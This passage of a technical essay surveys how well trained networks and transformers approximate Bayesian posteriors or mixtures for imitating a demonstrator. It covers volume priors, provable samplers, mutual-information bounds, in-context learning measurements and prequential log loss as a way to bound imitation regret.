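The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smallest network. "Random" means the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images. Gradient descent's advantage over random usually shrank with more data, although for a deeper network on digits it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Even at 600 images, gradient descent was clearly better in every comparison. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks differ from ordinary ones, whose weights vary continuously.

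In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of the low-loss region around networks trained on different amounts of data. On a small set of digits or photographs, a network trained only on that set had a much larger region than one trained on more data, but the network trained on more data generalized far better. This fits the idea that training favors large volumes. It also shows why a volume prior can't replace data, since the networks that generalized better were less probable until more examples ruled out the others. The pattern failed in some cases for arithmetic modulo 97 and for an artificial task of separating spirals of points, where training found networks with smaller volumes than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues note that many small regions could together have more total volume than one large region.

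*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the strongest version fails in a simple model, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several larger ones, which act like the layers of a network. As the layers get wider, Guess and Check eventually predicts new measurements no better than random weights that ignore the data, while gradient descent is known to generalize well in this problem. If the network gets more layers instead of wider ones, Guess and Check's predictions become perfect, at least for networks without nonlinear steps and with a suitably scaled Gaussian prior.

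Gradient descent often does better than the posterior, so a trained network might imitate a person better than the neighborhood bound suggests. But the bound doesn't explain that improvement, because its proof applies only to the mixture. A guarantee for such a network needs an argument about the training algorithm.

### Algorithms with proofs

One alternative is to replace ordinary training with an algorithm that provably samples the posterior. This is hard because a network's posterior usually has many separate peaks, and a sampler can get stuck on one of them. For networks with one hidden layer, McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, avoid this problem by adding auxiliary random variables that are noisy copies of each neuron's input. The sampler draws these variables first and then draws the weights given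 their values. Under the right conditions, the logarithm of the density curves downward everywhere in both steps, so neither density has separate peaks, and known algorithms can sample each one in a number of iterations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The main condition is that the network has many parameters relative to the data:

Kd ≥ C(βN)²

Here K is the number of neurons, d the number of inputs, N the number of observations and C a constant. The number β has the same role as the reduced learning rate in earlier sections. If we ignore C, 10,000 observations at β = 1 require 100 million parameters, and doubling the observations quadruples that number.

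McDonald and Barron's analysis gives error bounds for the grid prior only if MK is of smaller order than N, where 1/M is the grid spacing. Fast sampling on such a grid would need M to be of larger order than N, so they have no single procedure that provably samples quickly and predicts well. They conjecture that Kd > CβN may be enough for fast sampling, which would reduce the 100 million parameters in the example to 10,000, again ignoring the constant.

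Khribch and Alquier have a bound that doesn't require the algorithm to match the posterior. Suppose an algorithm produces randomly chosen weights θ from n independent observations, S. For any α between 0 and 1,

average Rényi divergence ≤ [α × average excess loss on S + I(θ, S)] / [n(1 − α)]

The Rényi divergence is related to KL divergence, and at α = ½ it is at least the squared Hellinger distance h². The excess loss measures how much worse θ fits the data than the true policy does, so it is zero or negative if θ fits at least as well. The mutual information I(θ, S) measures how much the chosen weights reveal about the data, and it replaces the prior-mass term.

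For some simple families, Khribch and Alquier prove that a form of gradient descent with added noise keeps this information, I, to at most half a nat per parameter. Suppose each observation records 100 independent yes-or-no choices with unknown rates, so I is at most 50 nats. With 10,000 observations and α = ½, the bound is 0.01 nats per observation if the weights fit as well as the true rates do. They also prove a bound for logistic regression after a finite number of gradient steps, with a separate term for the error from stopping early. These results don't extend to deep networks, or to a demonstrator whose actions depend on her earlier ones.

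### Networks that learn to predict like a mixture

A trained network can also act as a Bayes mixture even if its weights are not a sample from any posterior. Through in-context learning, a transformer trained on many people's records can use part of a new person's record to adapt its predictions while its weights stay fixed. The relevant prior is the distribution of demonstrators in the training data, and the predictor with the lowest expected training loss is the Bayes mixture under that prior. If one in a million training demonstrators closely resembles the new one, the prior-mass term is only 13.8 nats. The remaining term is η, the per-step loss from failing to match the mixture exactly.

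Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured η in *Learning Source Structure*, using artificial sources for which they could compute the mixture numerically. In one task, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, and each value follows its own random pattern. The code linking pairs to symbols changes with every sequence, so the network must infer it from context. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture's expected divergence from the source was 0.026 nats per symbol. For two-layer transformers it was 0.093 to 0.099, slightly worse than for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. For eight-layer transformers with more training, it was about 0.028. At that rate, using an eight-layer transformer instead of the mixture would add less than 2 nats over another 1,000 symbols to the mixture's own 26.

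The transformers also failed where the mixture failed. Feder and Urbanke trained some of them on 64 symbols with a fixed code, then tested them on sequences with the symbols relabeled at random. No candidate in the mixture fits such a sequence, so the mixture's divergence does not go to zero. After 1,024 symbols, the divergence was 1.59 nats per symbol for the mixture and 1.60 for the transformer. A small η therefore does not reduce an approximation gap.

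Pretrained language models are less exact. Chlon and colleagues gave two versions of the model Qwen2.5 sequences of 256 random zeros and ones, then compared their next prediction with a Bayesian one. After mixing in 1 percent of uniform choice, the extra loss was 0.014 nats for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Both losses are several times the Bayesian predictor's own expected divergence at that point, which is about 0.002 nats. On a harder task, predicting a digit from two numerical variables, the smaller model's extra loss was 0.22 nats after 100 examples.

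A Bayesian predictor's forecasts don't depend on the order of independent examples, but a language model's often do. Chlon and colleagues argue that this matters for prediction only through the log loss it causes, which η already includes. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes another departure from Bayesian prediction, which Falck and colleagues found in 2024. When a Bayesian predictor extends a record with its own samples, its forecasts may change in any one run but stay the same on average across runs. The forecasts of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B instead drifted in a consistent direction, especially on longer sequences. These models are old, but an imitator with the same fault would gradually change its behavior in response only to its own actions.

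A value of η measured on familiar sequences may also be too low for unfamiliar ones. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 tiny networks, each trained with one type of situation left out. In the omitted situation, the networks diverged from the exact Bayesian prediction about ten times as much as they did overall, though still far less than a random baseline did. Nobody has measured η for human demonstrators, because nobody can compute the exact mixture for them.

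### Measuring the log loss during training

A designer can avoid comparing the network with a mixture by adding up the network's log losses as it predicts each demonstrated action before training on it. This sum is called the sequential or prequential log loss, and its expected value is the regret plus the entropy of the demonstrator's actions. The measurement needs no prior and works for any training method, but it requires a single pass because the network may have memorized actions it has already trained on.

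Suppose the losses over a million actions total 620,000 nats. If we know that the demonstrator picks A at a rate of 0.3, her expected loss is about 611,000 nats, so the estimated regret is about 9,000 nats, or 0.009 per action. But we don't know a person's entropy, and from the total alone we can conclude only that the regret is probably not much above 620,000 nats. For human text, the range of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' entropy estimates leaves the regret uncertain by about 350 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is far too much for a useful guarantee about events.

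The unknown entropy cancels when we compare two imitators' losses on the same record. If a second network's losses total 615,000 nats, its loss is 5,000 nats lower than the first's, whatever the demonstrator's policy. Sequential log loss can therefore rank training methods reliably even when it can't show that any is good enough.

The measurement covers only the actions in the record. Extending it to later actions requires a further assumption, such as that the demonstrator behaves the same way in every episode and the environment resets in between. Under that assumption, a saved version of the network picked at random has an expected divergence in a new episode equal to the total regret divided by the number of episodes, because each version predicted an episode it had not yet trained on. If the demonstrator's habits or the kinds of situations change, the past losses do not guarantee this.

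Rare disasters are also hard to detect from the total. In the earlier example, a fatal action with probability 0.00001 per step adds only about 10 nats over a million actions. Chance typically moves the total by almost 400 nats, even for the rate-0.3 demonstrator, whose entropy we know exactly.
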